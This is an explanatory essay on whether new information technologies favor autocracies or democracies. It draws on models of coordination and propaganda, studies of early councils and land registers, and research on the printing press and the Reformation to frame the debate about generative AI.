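# Do new information technologies favor autocracies or democracies? The historical evidence and what it implies for generative AI

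## What the question means and how it can be tested

Political scientists, economists and historians study the relation between information technology and political regimes. They ask who gains power when people acquire a new way to record, copy, send or analyse information, such as the printing press, the radio, the smartphone or generative AI. The rapid spread of such a technology is an information technology shock. In a democracy, rulers can lose power in free and fair elections, and citizens have the rights that make such elections possible. In an autocracy, no free and fair election can remove the rulers. Hybrid regimes hold real elections but tilt them heavily toward the incumbents.

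### Two rival claims

The hopeful answer is known as liberation technology. In *Liberation Technology* (2010), the political scientist Larry Diamond used the term for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. He had in mind mainly the computer, the internet and the mobile phone. Unlike radio and television, which send one message to many people, these technologies also let those people reply and find one another.

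Diamond opened with a case from China. In March 2003 police in Guangzhou detained Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old who could not show a residence permit, and three days later he died in custody after a brutal beating. A local newspaper exposed the case, websites across the country copied the report, and citizens began to post their own experiences of the detention system for rural migrants. In June the government announced that it would close all of the system's centres, more than 800 of them. But local officials jailed one of the editors who had pursued the story, and the authorities shut down the website of the editor's lawyer and arrested the lawyer years later. Optimists and pessimists could both cite the episode, and Diamond thought both had a point. He concluded that people, organisations and governments would decide who prevailed. He did not make the stronger claim that now shares the name,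 that a technology helps citizens more than it helps autocrats.

The opposite claim, autocratic advantage, is that a technology helps autocracies more than it helps democracies or the opponents of autocrats. Its best-known statement is the historian Yuval Noah Harari's Atlantic essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions over many people and institutions, while a dictatorship gathers both in one place. Nobody using twentieth-century tools could process everything that reached the centre fast enough to decide well, and Harari gives this as one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one.

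Machine learning could reverse the handicap. Algorithms improve with more data, so Harari argues that a government that ignores privacy and pools the records of a billion people will get better algorithms than one that holds partial records on a million. He forecast only that this may happen, and he supported the forecast with a hypothetical state that orders all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced.

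People still make both claims. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page describes one future in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and their earlier statements, and another in which the state uses an AI agent to monitor each citizen.

### Survival, erosion and performance

Harari's essay makes three predictions, and each could come true or fail independently of the others. The first is about how long autocracies last, and its example is a future North Korea that makes people wear bracelets that detect anger at a picture of the leader. The second is about the decay of democracies, in which bots learn to manipulate voters' emotions until elections turn into "an emotional puppet show". The third, illustrated by a DNA database, is about whether one kind of state outperforms the other in science and wealth.

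The survival question is about regime stability, meaning how likely a system of rule, democratic or autocratic, is to last through a given period. Answering it requires comparing the two kinds of regime, because a technology may stabilize both. If a technology cut an autocracy's annual chance of collapse from 4 to 3 per cent and a democracy's from 2 to 1 per cent, the autocracy's expected life would rise from 25 years to 33 and the democracy's from 50 to 100. The technology would help autocracies last longer without giving them an advantage over democracies.

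Democracies can also decay without an autocrat's help. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), by Carles Boix, starts from the premise that the losers of elections accept defeat as long as they expect more from living under elections than from backing an authoritarian alternative. That depends on how far apart people's interests are and how hard it is to shut part of the population out of politics. New technology can alter both, by fragmenting and polarising public opinion and by making exclusion easier to enforce. Boix expects AI to damage democracy more in poorer and peripheral economies than in rich ones, partly for economic reasons unrelated to the flow of information.

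Performance raises the dictator's dilemma, the choice between the economic gains of open communication and the political safety of restricting it. Western observers debated this dilemma in the 1980s in relation to computers in Communist states. A ruler who chooses safety may stay in power for decades while the economy falls behind. A long-lived autocracy is therefore not necessarily efficient, and evidence that autocracies innovate less does not show that they are about to fall.

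### Coordination and the arithmetic of crowds

Most explanations of how information technology shifts power rely on one or more of four mechanisms: coordination, persuasion, surveillance capacity and the ruler's information problem.

Coordination means that people learn that enough others will act to make it worth acting themselves. The police can easily arrest one protester but not a hundred thousand, so whether a person joins depends on how many others that person expects to see. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, models this decision mathematically. It defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must join before the net benefits of joining begin to exceed the net costs for that person.

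Take 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts to protest alone. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the crowd grows one by one until all 100 are protesting.

If the person with threshold 1 instead waits for two others, the instigator still starts, but everybody else now wants to see at least two protesters. Nobody joins, and the protest ends with one participant. This one change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, so an opinion poll could hardly distinguish the two crowds.

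The same example shows how small pieces of information can determine whether a protest spreads, without changing what anyone thinks of the government. If the police know enough to detain only the person with threshold 50, the crowd stops at 50, because the next person is waiting for 51. If a censor hides the instigator, nobody else joins. In the square where the protest failed, everyone will join if a text message convinces one of the two people with threshold 2 that a second protester is already out.

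The cascade in Granovetter's crowd is unusually easy to stop because only one person has each threshold. If two people had each threshold from 0 to 49, no single arrest or change of mind could stop it. How much one phone call or one arrest matters depends on how much of this redundancy a real population has, which nobody can measure before the event. The economist Timur Kuran made this point central to his 1991 explanation of the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. People under a repressive government hide their real opinion of the regime because voicing it is dangerous, a practice called preference falsification. This also hides their thresholds from their neighbours as much as from the police, so a regime can look solid until very shortly before it falls.

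Better communication helps a crowd coordinate if its members already know that they want the regime gone. But people who doubt that the next government would be any better may learn from one another that the doubt is widespread, and stay home.

### Persuasion, surveillance and the ruler's ignorance

Persuasion is changing what people believe or want, as distinct from what they dare to do. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models dictators who stay in power mainly through persuasion, by convincing the public that they are competent. In the model, citizens cannot observe competence directly, so they infer it from their living standards, from state propaganda and from what an informed elite tells them through independent media. If they conclude that the dictator is incompetent, they revolt. The dictator can spend money on propaganda, on censorship, on buying off the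 elite or on the police. A new medium changes the price of these options, and may well make one cheaper and another more expensive.

Propaganda can also work without changing people's opinion of their government. *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026), Malika Talgatova's review of the research, describes messages that leave people's grievances alone but disrupt coordination by convincing those willing to protest that nobody else will. In one study the review covers, propaganda against foreign rivals increased resentment of those rivals but did little or nothing to improve people's view of their own regime. A finding that propaganda "works" is therefore of limited use unless we know which beliefs or attitudes it changed.

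Surveillance capacity is a state's ability to know who its people are, what they own and what they do. For most of history, labour limited this capacity. According to Page, the East German political police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people and ran about 190,000 informants toward the end of the regime to watch a population of 16 million, or roughly one watcher for every 60 inhabitants. Machines reduce the labour needed, but they also make errors. Harari describes how Israel uses algorithms, drones and intercepted messages to control some 2.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank with surprisingly few soldiers. He also describes how security forces there arrested a labourer in October 2017 because translation software had mistranslated "good morning" as "hurt them". Citizens can use similar tools to watch the state. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched a project whose software, Rosie,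 identifies suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

The ruler's information problem is an autocrat's difficulty in learning the truth from subjects and officials who are afraid to tell it or profit from hiding it. Talgatova notes that autocrats need credible information about the intentions of the elite, who might stage a coup, and the grievances of the public, who might revolt. Fear deprives the ruler of both by keeping people quiet. A freer press would help the ruler by reporting on corrupt governors, but it would also show angry citizens how many others are angry.

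Much of the case for autocratic advantage depends on this mechanism. Harari's billion pooled records are more useful than a million partial ones only if they are accurate, and a provincial official who inflates the harvest figures will inflate them in a database too. Harari's argument is much stronger if cameras, sensors and payment records let a ruler bypass the official altogether, but autocracies still have their old problem of false reports if the data come from people who are afraid to tell the truth.

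### Edmond's model of propaganda and revolt

The economist Chris Edmond, in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013), built a model in which rulers use propaganda to stop citizens from coordinating. Call the regime's strength θ. The rulers know θ and the citizens do not. The regime falls if the share of citizens who join an uprising is larger than θ. Each citizen receives a private signal

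x = θ + a + noise,

where a is the amount by which propaganda exaggerates the regime's strength. Exaggeration is costly, so rulers use it only where it pays. The citizens are not naive. They know that rulers have a motive to exaggerate and they discount what they hear, but none of them can observe a.

A citizen with a low signal has reason to join because the regime is probably weak and other citizens have probably received low signals too. Edmond shows that the game has only one equilibrium, in which regimes weaker than a critical strength θ* fall and stronger ones survive. Anything that raises θ* therefore makes regimes easier to overthrow.

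A communication technology enters the model through the number of signals each citizen receives, n, and the precision of each signal, α, which is high when there is little noise. If n stays fixed and α rises far enough, the regime becomes harder to overthrow. This happens because precise signals give nearly everyone almost the same reading of the regime's strength, so a small exaggeration can move nearly everyone from joining an uprising to staying at home. When signals are noisy, citizens' readings vary widely, and the same exaggeration changes the decisions of only a few.

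If n increases instead, citizens can combine more signals, so their total precision rises to nα, but the rulers have more signals to distort, which raises their costs. In Edmond's result, the higher cost has the larger effect and the regime becomes easier to overthrow, unless there are strong economies of scale in controlling information. For example, if distorting one newspaper costs one unit and distorting a hundred costs a hundred, a varied press endangers the ruler. If a licensing office or a filter at the border can distort all hundred for three units, the variety offers citizens little protection, and the extra precision may even help the regime.

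The key question for any medium is how quickly the effort needed to control it grows as its outlets multiply, because the number of voices alone does not determine whether autocracies or democracies gain.

Edmond's model has no opposition leader who can answer the propaganda. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) adds one. Both sides know the regime's true strength, and both can spend resources to shift what citizens hear. A regime on the brink of collapse spends nothing on propaganda, but the opposition still spends, and it spends more when citizens' signals are more precise. More precise signals therefore help whoever can reach citizens, which in many autocracies is only the ruler. The two models are not strictly comparable, because the second assumes that citizens take every message at face value.

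### Why correlations mislead

Models can show which effects are possible. The obvious way to find out which ones occurred is to count democracies and autocracies before and after a technology arrives. Thomas Carothers, in *Why Technology Hasn't Delivered More Democracy* (2015), did this for the first fifteen years of the century. Smartphones and social media had spread and billions of people had gained access to the internet, but there were basically no more democracies than in 2000.

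That does not show that the technology was useless to democrats, nor does the longer life of dictatorships in the digital decades show that it was useful to dictators. Diamond, one of six experts whom Carothers consulted, pointed to other changes in the same years, including the growing influence of China, Russia and Iran and the weakening resolve of the established democracies. The technology may have helped democrats while these forces cancelled the gain, but counting regimes cannot show whether this happened. Patrick Meier's draft review of the evidence, *Do “Liberation Technologies” Change the Balance of Power* (2011), quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's verdict that separating out the technology's effect is "exceedingly difficult".

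The same difficulty arises within a single country. In Malaysia, then a hybrid regime, internet access rose from 15 per cent of the population in 2000 to 66 per cent in 2009. In March 2008 the ruling coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since independence. Diamond gives some credit to online journalism, above all to the news site Malaysiakini, which reported scandals that establishment newspapers would not cover. But in the same period the opposition was uniting, the government was blundering, and a better-educated generation was reaching voting age. Diamond admits that these causes are hard to separate.

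Governments also choose which technologies to allow and on what terms. Malaysia's rulers controlled print and broadcasting but left the internet relatively free. China let hundreds of millions of people online through a handful of state-run operators. Data on "internet access" in the two countries therefore don't measure the same thing.

Rulers' choices about which technologies to adopt can create a correlation even when the technology has no effect. Suppose ten secure autocracies each have a 10 per cent chance of falling within a decade, ten insecure ones each have a 40 per cent chance, and a new medium changes neither figure. The secure rulers allow the medium and the insecure ones ban it. After ten years, about one of the ten autocracies that allowed it and about four of the ten that banned it have fallen, so the medium appears to protect dictators. With surveillance cameras the bias may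 be the opposite, because insecure rulers are more likely to buy them, and the cameras would then appear to cause autocracies to fall.

It is also easy to confuse the effects of a medium with those of its content. Of the studies that Talgatova reviews, one links early exposure to the entertainment channels of Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian media owner and later prime minister, with lower civic engagement and more support for his populist politics. Another finds that dramas that acknowledge corruption but show the state defeating it make viewers in an authoritarian country more likely to believe that their government can fix such problems. Both findings are about particular programming rather than television itself, since the same sets could have carried an opposition news channel.

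Finally, most measured effects are local and short-lived, while a change of regime is national and lasting. The Sun Zhigang affair ended a regulation but left the Communist Party in control. National measures of democracy can also miss real local gains. Martin Tisné, another expert Carothers consulted, argued that citizens were using technology to hold schools, mayors and local budgets to account. Research on control and repression is just as hard to summarize. Talgatova quotes an earlier review that says "virtually every conceivable relationship has been found" between these tactics and dissent, from chilling effects to backlash, and reports that the long-term effect on regime stability remains unsettled.

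A natural experiment removes some of these difficulties by using an accident to separate cause from correlation. For example, a ridge may block a new radio station's signal from some villages and not from others. Neither the villagers nor the government chose who would hear it, so if the villages with reception later vote or riot differently, the broadcasts are the likely cause. But a village behind a ridge may also be poorer or further from a road, which could explain the difference. Researchers therefore calculate the signal each village would receive if the land were flat, and compare villages that would receive similar signals on flat land but receive different ones because of the terrain. They can also use the staggered arrival of a mobile network, or a change of programmes made for reasons unconnected with politics.

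The method has limits. Listeners talk to people in the next valley who couldn't receive the broadcast, which usually makes the effect look smaller than it was. The result applies only to what that station broadcast in those years. And because all the villages live under the same government, the comparison can show that a broadcast changed votes or started violence, but not whether it made the regime fall sooner. To test that, researchers have to go back to comparing countries, and there are only about two hundred of them.

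## Writing, land records and the councils of early states

The oldest evidence that information technology can favor autocracy comes from taxation. A ruler who knows what people produce can tax them more heavily without driving them to revolt. For most of history, rulers could learn this either by asking the people who grew the crops, usually by governing with a council, or by sending officials to measure the fields and write down the results.

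In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) argue that councils were more likely to arise where harvests were hard to observe, and that a bureaucracy could replace them. Stasavage applies this argument to several thousand years of history in his book *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), where he calls government by council "early democracy". Among the Huron of North America, for instance, councils met at the level of the village, the tribe and the confederation. In all early democracies the ruler needed people's active consent, but there were no elections under universal suffrage, and some councils admitted only a small elite.

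### Guessing the harvest

Suppose a ruler taxes villages that each need 40 sacks of grain to live on. Half of them harvest 100 sacks and half harvest 60, but the ruler cannot tell which are which. If the ruler demands 60 sacks from each, the rich villages pay. The poor ones would have nothing left, so they flee or revolt and pay nothing, and the ruler collects an average of 30 sacks per village. If the ruler demands only 20, every village pays, but each rich village keeps 40 sacks it could have spared. A ruler who knew every harvest would take 60 from the rich villages and 20 from the poor ones, an average of 40.

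A council can recover part of this loss. Its members know their own harvests, but they will admit to a good one only if they want something the tax pays for, such as protection from raiders. Suppose the rich villages agree to pay 45 sacks towards a common defence and the poor ones 20. The ruler now collects 32.5 sacks on average, which is more than guessing brings in, and nobody flees. Because the ruler depends on what its members know, the council can have influence without a formal veto.

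Officials who measured every harvest would bring in the full 40 sacks, minus their cost. If they cost less than 7.5 sacks per village, the ruler would do better without the council. Writing, surveying and soil maps all reduce that cost, as digital surveillance does today.

If every village harvested 80 sacks, the average harvest would be the same, but the ruler could demand 40 from each without asking or measuring anything. The theory therefore predicts that councils depend on how much harvests vary from place to place, whatever the average harvest.

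Stasavage adds that people also had bargaining power when they could leave or when the ruler needed them to fight. Among Native American groups in western North America, councils existed in more than three-quarters of the groups with between 0.2 and 1 person per square mile, and in none of the groups with more than 25. He attributes this to people in crowded places having nowhere else to go.

### Testing the theory

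Ahmed and Stasavage tested the prediction on the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a database in which anthropologists have coded the institutions of pre-industrial societies around the world. About 60 per cent of the societies had a local or central council. To measure how hard harvests were to observe, they took estimates of how many calories the land could yield in squares roughly 10 kilometres across and calculated the standard deviation over nine neighbouring squares. The estimates assume no irrigation or fertiliser, so they should reflect natural conditions rather than government action.

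Societies on more variable land were more likely to have councils. The *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* reports a coefficient of 0.064 (standard error 0.022) across 158 societies, after adjusting for region and geography. Because the scale for variability is close to logarithmic, a society on land ten times as variable was about 15 percentage points more likely to have a council. The relationship is statistically clear, but variability, region and geography together account for only about a tenth of the variation in whether societies had councils.

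The second test concerned bureaucrats, officials the ruler chose from outside his or her family. About a third of the societies had them. Among societies without bureaucrats, those with councils had considerably more variable land than those without. Among societies with bureaucrats, this difference almost disappeared. The theory predicts this if officials can supply the information that a ruler would otherwise need from a council. But this group is so small that chance could also hide a correlation.

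Writing fits the same pattern, but only indirectly. The data support the claim that rulers with written records no longer needed a council to learn about the harvest, though they might still have kept one for other reasons. The data do not show that writing destroyed councils, since societies with writing were just as likely to have them as societies without it.

All of this evidence is correlational. Councils might instead have arisen to manage trade or food-sharing, which variable land could encourage, but Stasavage reports that the relationship remains after adjusting for both. However, when the comparison also adjusts for each society's main crop, the coefficient falls to 0.052 and is no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample shrinks to 128. The relationship is also strong in Mesoamerica and the Andes but absent in Africa. Ahmed and Stasavage expected some such variation,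 because hidden harvests give people leverage only where they can credibly threaten to revolt or leave.

The closest thing to a natural experiment is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. Maize, potatoes and wheat reached new continents and changed how much potential harvests varied from place to place. Societies where the exchange raised local variability more were also more likely to have councils, which makes a fixed feature of the landscape a less likely explanation for the result. But this is a comparison between different societies, so it cannot show that any one of them created a council after its harvests became harder to observe.

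*The Origins of Political Institutions and Property Rights* (Benati, Guerriero and Zaina, 2022) follows 44 Mesopotamian polities over time, with data for every half-century from 3050 to 1750 BCE, and reaches a different conclusion. It measures hidden production by the spread of vine-growing, which outsiders found particularly hard to monitor. As vine-growing spread, farmers gained stronger rights to their land, but political power did not become more widely shared. Power-sharing increased when growing seasons were colder and farming yielded less. The paper argues that elites who could not credibly promise to share the proceeds had to secure others' cooperation by giving them control over taxes and public works.

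This is a serious challenge because it comes from the region with the best early records and directly tests the link between hidden production and shared power. But it covers only one region and one crop, and vines may be a poor proxy for the grain that fed most people and supplied most tax revenue.

Other critics object to what the database counts as democracy. Carugati, in *Origins of early democracy*, points out that these studies use the word to mean only that a council was present, so a council that debated every tax and one that only voiced approval of the king could both count. Visnjic (2020), in *Rediscovering Democracy*, notes that Stasavage's definition puts the Roman Republic in the same category as the Mesopotamian kingdom of Mari, although Rome had more in common with the modern United States. Visnjic adds that many democratic Greek cities levied no direct taxes, so their rulers'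 ignorance of the harvest cannot explain why they were democratic.

### Scribes, surveyors and soil maps

Stasavage's book describes the technologies that made officials useful. Of the texts that archaeologists have found at the Mesopotamian city of Ur, 85 per cent record economic transactions. Under the Third Dynasty of Ur, around 2100 BCE, scribes used methods equivalent to solving quadratic equations to map plots of land for official registers. Richardson (2023), in *Review of The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, cites this dynasty as a case where a few people monopolised writing and used it to control the many.

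The Chinese government standardised the country's script in the third century BCE. Chinese characters do not depend on pronunciation, so officials who spoke mutually unintelligible dialects could read the same order. Later governments made "fish scale" maps, named after their scale-shaped areas, which showed the quality of the land in great local detail. Officials used them to set a different tax rate for each plot. One surviving example dates from the late fourteenth century, at the beginning of the Ming dynasty. The Aztecs kept similar registers, which listed each household's land and used symbols for different types of soil.

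Who could read the records also mattered. The Inka kept theirs on khipus, knotted strings whose colour, length and order carried information, and apparently only state officials could interpret them. An alphabet is much easier to learn, and so some scholars have argued that alphabets made societies more democratic. Stasavage is sceptical, because the Romans, who ruled an empire, did as much as anyone to spread the alphabet.

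European rulers had much less information and fewer officials. The Domesday Book, the English crown's eleventh-century register of taxable wealth, contains almost nothing about soil quality, and its assessments are based on notional measures of land. Philip IV of France (reigned 1285–1314), despite his reputation for centralising power, employed only a few dozen permanent central officials. He had to negotiate with one local group after another to raise money.

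Stasavage compares central government revenue as a share of everything the economy produced:

| State | Approximate date | Revenue as share of production |
|---|---|---|
| China under the Song dynasty | 1086 | 10 per cent |
| Iraq under the Abbasid Caliphate | 850 | 7 per cent |
| England and France | 1300 | 1 per cent |

These are rough estimates, and they leave out local taxes such as the tithes Europeans paid to the church. Stasavage concludes that including tithes would not change the overall picture.

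The Ming maps may have helped to sustain autocracy in China, but they cannot have created it. Chinese kings had a bureaucracy by the Western Zhou period, which began in 1047 BCE, more than two thousand years before the maps. We also do not know whether Chinese officials displaced earlier councils. In the Democracy Paradox interview *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline*, Stasavage says that the oldest Chinese writings contain no tradition of council government, so nobody can tell what came before. The clearest signs of assemblies come from the later Zhou period, after central authority had weakened. This supports the idea that weak rulers have to consult, but it provides little evidence about the effect of records.

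Autocracies also lost their lead in taxation. According to *The Great Revenue Divergence*, by the late eighteenth century England and France each collected more revenue per person than the major non-Western empires. England had a powerful parliament by then, but the French national assembly, the Estates General, had not met for well over a century. An assembly's consent to taxes therefore cannot fully explain the higher revenue.

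In *The Paradox of Power*, Ma and Rubin (2018) ask why absolute rulers, including China's emperors, often collected so little tax. They trace the problem to the relationship between rulers and their agents, since a ruler whom no law restrains cannot credibly promise not to prey on others. Better land records do not solve this problem, because even a ruler who knows what a field should yield has to rely on officials to collect the tax.

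### When consent comes before bureaucracy

In Stasavage's sequencing thesis, whether a strong bureaucracy leads to autocracy depends on whether it came before or after councils. A ruler who already has officials to assess and collect taxes has little reason to create a council. If councils come first, people get used to acting together, and they may be able to restrain the ruler and manage the officials even after the state has become strong.

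Iraq illustrates the first path. In Arabia before Islam, rulers governed through councils. They had no bureaucracy, and unhappy nomads could move away. In the seventh century Arab armies conquered Iraq, where the Sasanian Empire had recently built a centralised system for taxing farmland. The conquerors kept the system and its officials, so the caliphs could rule with little consultation, and their office became hereditary. Stasavage suggests that if the conquest had come a century earlier, the Arabs would have had no bureaucracy to inherit and the region's political history might have been very different.

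England followed the second path. Parliament was well established before the country built a large tax bureaucracy in the eighteenth century, and Parliament directed that effort. A monarch acting alone might have used the same officials to govern without Parliament. Stasavage warns in the interview that establishing a legislature first doesn't guarantee it will keep its power, because an executive can still weaken it by governing more and more through the bureaucracy.

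The type of bureaucracy may matter as much as the timing. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) uses texts and physical remains such as palaces, plazas and monuments to score 40 cases from 31 early polities on how concentrated power was and how far ordinary people could take part in government. Polities that selected officials for their ability and bound them by rules tended to be less autocratic, while autocrats relied on relatives and clients. These autocrats had to choose between able subordinates who might rebel and loyal ones who performed badly, a problem called the loyalty-competence trade-off.

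The same study found that autocracy was more common where rulers lived off mines, trade routes, royal estates or war booty. Such rulers needed their subjects' taxes less, so they had less reason to bargain over the harvest or even to measure it. These results are also correlations, and they cannot show whether writing helped autocrats, because the study counted writing with a restricted audience as one sign of autocracy.

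Feinman and colleagues also found that early European polities were no more democratic on average than those of Asia or the Americas. This agrees with Stasavage's view that Europeans did not invent democracy, but it means that events after the fall of Rome have to explain Europe's distinctive path. That explanation fits only the western half of the former empire. In Byzantium, the eastern half, the emperor and the bureaucracy gradually took over the Senate's powers, and Leo VI, who ruled from 886 to 912, abolished what remained of them.

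Visnjic adds that the book never discusses the Roman Republic, which was a model for many of the founders of the United States and was far larger than the small societies where early democracy is supposed to thrive. Richardson finds the division into democracies and autocracies too binary and asks whether there should be more categories.

England also fits poorly with the idea that democracy grew out of weak government, because its kings were strong by European standards. They were taxing land by about the year 1000, when other European rulers could not, and in the fourteenth century they made towns send representatives to Parliament without binding instructions. Elsewhere in Europe, a town could often block a tax by forbidding its delegate to agree to it. English kings removed this obstacle for their own convenience, but the change also let Parliament make decisions for the whole country,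 and Parliament eventually became more powerful than the crown.

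## The printing press and the newspaper

Land registers mostly helped the rulers who could afford to keep them, but anyone with some capital could set up a printing press. A common story credits printing with the rise of representative government. In this account, cheap books taught people to read and argue for themselves, and these readers broke with the Church and in time demanded a say in how their rulers governed.

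Parliaments could appear without printing, and printing was not enough to preserve them. When Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450, the English Parliament was already about two hundred years old. Printers in China had by then worked for centuries under emperors who shared power with no elected assembly. In France the Estates General stopped meeting after 1614, although Paris was one of the largest centres of printing in Europe. Printing could still have made representative government more likely, and the first place to look for that effect is the Protestant Reformation, the first mass movement to use the press.

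### Distance from Mainz

In October 1517 Martin Luther, a professor of theology at Wittenberg, circulated 95 theses against the sale of indulgences, which promised believers early release from purgatory. Within months, printers in several German cities had reprinted them. Between 1517 and 1520 Luther wrote 30 publications that sold over 300,000 copies. Most people could not read, but pamphlets suited reading aloud. A typical one had only about eight pages and was easy to hide. Carrying paper overland was expensive and there was no copyright, so a text usually spread when a printer in another town copied it. People in or near a town with a press therefore had much better access to Luther's ideas.

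A simple comparison of cities does not show that this access changed anyone's religion. In the working paper *Printing and Protestants*, the economist Jared Rubin (2012) found that European cities with a press by 1500 were, if anything, less likely to become Protestant than cities without one. Printers had settled in large towns and the seats of bishops, where the Church was one of their best customers, ordering liturgical books, propaganda for war against the Turks and the indulgences that Luther attacked. The Church was also in a strong position to resist reform in those places. After adjusting for size, bishops, universities, trade and location, Rubin found that cities with a press were 11 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. But he found no clear difference in 1530, when pamphlets should have mattered most.

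Rubin suspected that this adjustment was incomplete, because nobody knows how many people in each city could read before printing arrived. Rubin therefore used distance from Mainz as a natural experiment. Gutenberg's partners and apprentices kept the method of casting metal type secret, so the craft spread outwards from Mainz roughly in circles. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press for this reason alone. If distance from Mainz had no other influence on religion, any extra Protestantism in the nearer cities must have come from their presses.

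Suppose 60 per cent of cities near Mainz had a press, compared with 40 per cent of similar cities further away, and 40 per cent of the near cities became Protestant, compared with 30 per cent of the far ones. The gap is 20 points for presses and 10 points for Protestantism, so the estimated effect of a press on a city's chance of becoming Protestant is 10/20, or 50 percentage points. Dividing by the gap in presses also magnifies errors. If something else about being near Mainz caused 4 of the 10 points, the true effect would be 6/20, or 30 points.

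With a more elaborate version of this method, Rubin estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city 52.1 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530, 43.6 points by 1560 and 28.7 points by 1600. The published article, *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014), puts the effect by 1600 at at least 29 points. Its first draft (Rubin 2011) gives a much larger figure for 1600, 57.4 points, but that estimate covers only the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation of German and neighbouring territories, and counts every city within 10 miles of a press, whether or not the city had its own. The draft found smaller effects across Western Europe as a whole.

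The main risk with this method is that Mainz is only about 250 miles from Wittenberg, so cities near one are often near the other. Rubin adjusted for the distance to Wittenberg and to Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform movement, and found that cities near Mainz were no more likely to have a bishop or to be self-governing. Still, the result for 1530 depends heavily on the assumption about distance, because the analysis shows no clear effect without it and an effect of 52 points with it. Another standard statistical method gave broadly similar but weaker results, and its estimate for 1600 was negative, though chance could explain that. The evidence that presses helped start the Reformation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they determined where it lasted.

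City-level data also cannot show whether pamphlets persuaded readers or helped them coordinate. Many readers may already have resented the Church and learned from a pamphlet only that people in distant towns did too.

### Competition between printers

A press is of little use to dissidents if its owner refuses to print for them. *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) studies how competition between printers affected what they published. Its preliminary draft, *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), describes why competition might matter. German city councils at first opposed the reformers and were also valuable customers, so a city's only printer risked losing the council's orders by printing Luther. Where there were several printers, usually only one had the council's work, and the others risked less by printing him.

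Printers often put sales before their own beliefs. All five major firms in Strasbourg printed Protestant works, including Johann Grüninger's, though he was a committed Catholic. In Erfurt, Johan Knappe published both Luther and the papal bull condemning him. Competition also made books cheaper. In an article for LSE's business blog, Dittmar and Seabold report that book prices in a city fell by 25 per cent when another printer entered the market.

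To measure the spread of Protestant ideas, they sorted religious publications by the wording of their titles, which were often longer than a tweet. They trained the method on 459 authors of known religion, and it classified the religion of 86 per cent correctly. They then asked whether cities with more printers before 1517 produced more Protestant works afterwards.

A positive answer would not settle the matter, since a city full of curious and discontented readers might attract both printers and Protestants. Dittmar and Seabold therefore used the deaths of printers as a natural experiment. A master printer's skills and contacts were hard to replace, and a death often broke up an agreement to limit competition. In Venice the two largest printers formed a syndicate in 1480, but both died within a year and it dissolved. New printers tended to enter the market after such deaths. The timing of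 a death is largely chance, so it should be unrelated to the townspeople's religious views.

The comparison covers 191 German-speaking cities and counts the active printers who died between 1508 and 1517, just before the Reformation. It adjusts for the number of firms in the previous decade, because cities with more printers will also have more deaths. In the draft's estimates, one additional firm led to about 134 more Protestant publications between 1518 and 1554 and made a city 18 percentage points more likely to produce at least 50.

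It also led to about 56 more Catholic publications. Competition thus seems to have increased religious printing on both sides, and the estimates are too imprecise to establish that Protestants gained more. The measure of competition also counts every firm active during a decade, so a printer who died and his successor might count as two competitors even if they never worked at the same time.

Printing had limited political effects. From the 1520s, many German cities passed laws that reformed worship, set up public schools and expanded welfare. Cities that had printed more Protestant works between 1518 and 1521 were more likely to pass such a law, by 6 to 9 percentage points for each additional standard deviation of output. These laws changed what city governments did but did not give more people a say in choosing those governments.

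Political division made the press especially hard to control. An imperial assembly banned Luther's works throughout the Empire in 1521, but power was divided among dozens of princes and 65 imperial cities, and Luther's own prince protected him. In Edmond's model, many outlets endanger a ruler when each additional one is hard to control. The emperor faced roughly that situation, unlike a prince or council with only one local printer.

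### What the princes gained

The Reformation ended the Catholic Church's religious monopoly in Western Europe, and secular princes took much of the wealth and power the Church lost. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2018) attributes this shift to new competition in providing rulers with legitimacy. Rulers had given the Church land, tax exemptions and a share of political power in exchange for its endorsement. Once Protestant theologians could also declare a ruler legitimate, rulers could demand better terms from both sides.

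The clearest evidence comes from the closure of monasteries, which held most of the Church's income-producing land. Cantoni and colleagues traced 3,094 monasteries in the German lands. Before 1517, the number of monasteries followed similar trends near towns that later became Protestant and those that remained Catholic. By 1600, it had fallen by more than two-thirds near the Protestant towns and by much less near the Catholic ones.

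Protestant theologians at first wanted this wealth to pay for pastors, schools and poor relief. Some of it did, but in 16 of the 18 Protestant territories in the study the lords enriched themselves substantially. The ruler of Hesse kept 40 per cent of its monastic wealth, and by 1565 monastery lands brought him 25,000 guilders a year, a seventh of all state revenue. In Ruppin the ruler's share of the land rose from 21 to 39 per cent over the century.

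The new wealth also paid for officials. Graduates of Protestant universities increasingly took administrative jobs, and students moved from theology towards law and the arts. New construction shifted from churches to palaces and government buildings. The same shift followed in territories where the date of conversion depended on an unexpected change of ruler, which makes it less likely that lords became Protestant because their economies were already changing.

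Ordinary people did not necessarily gain religious freedom either. The Reformation had given believers in Europe a choice between churches, but the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 established that in most German territories the prince would make that choice for his subjects.

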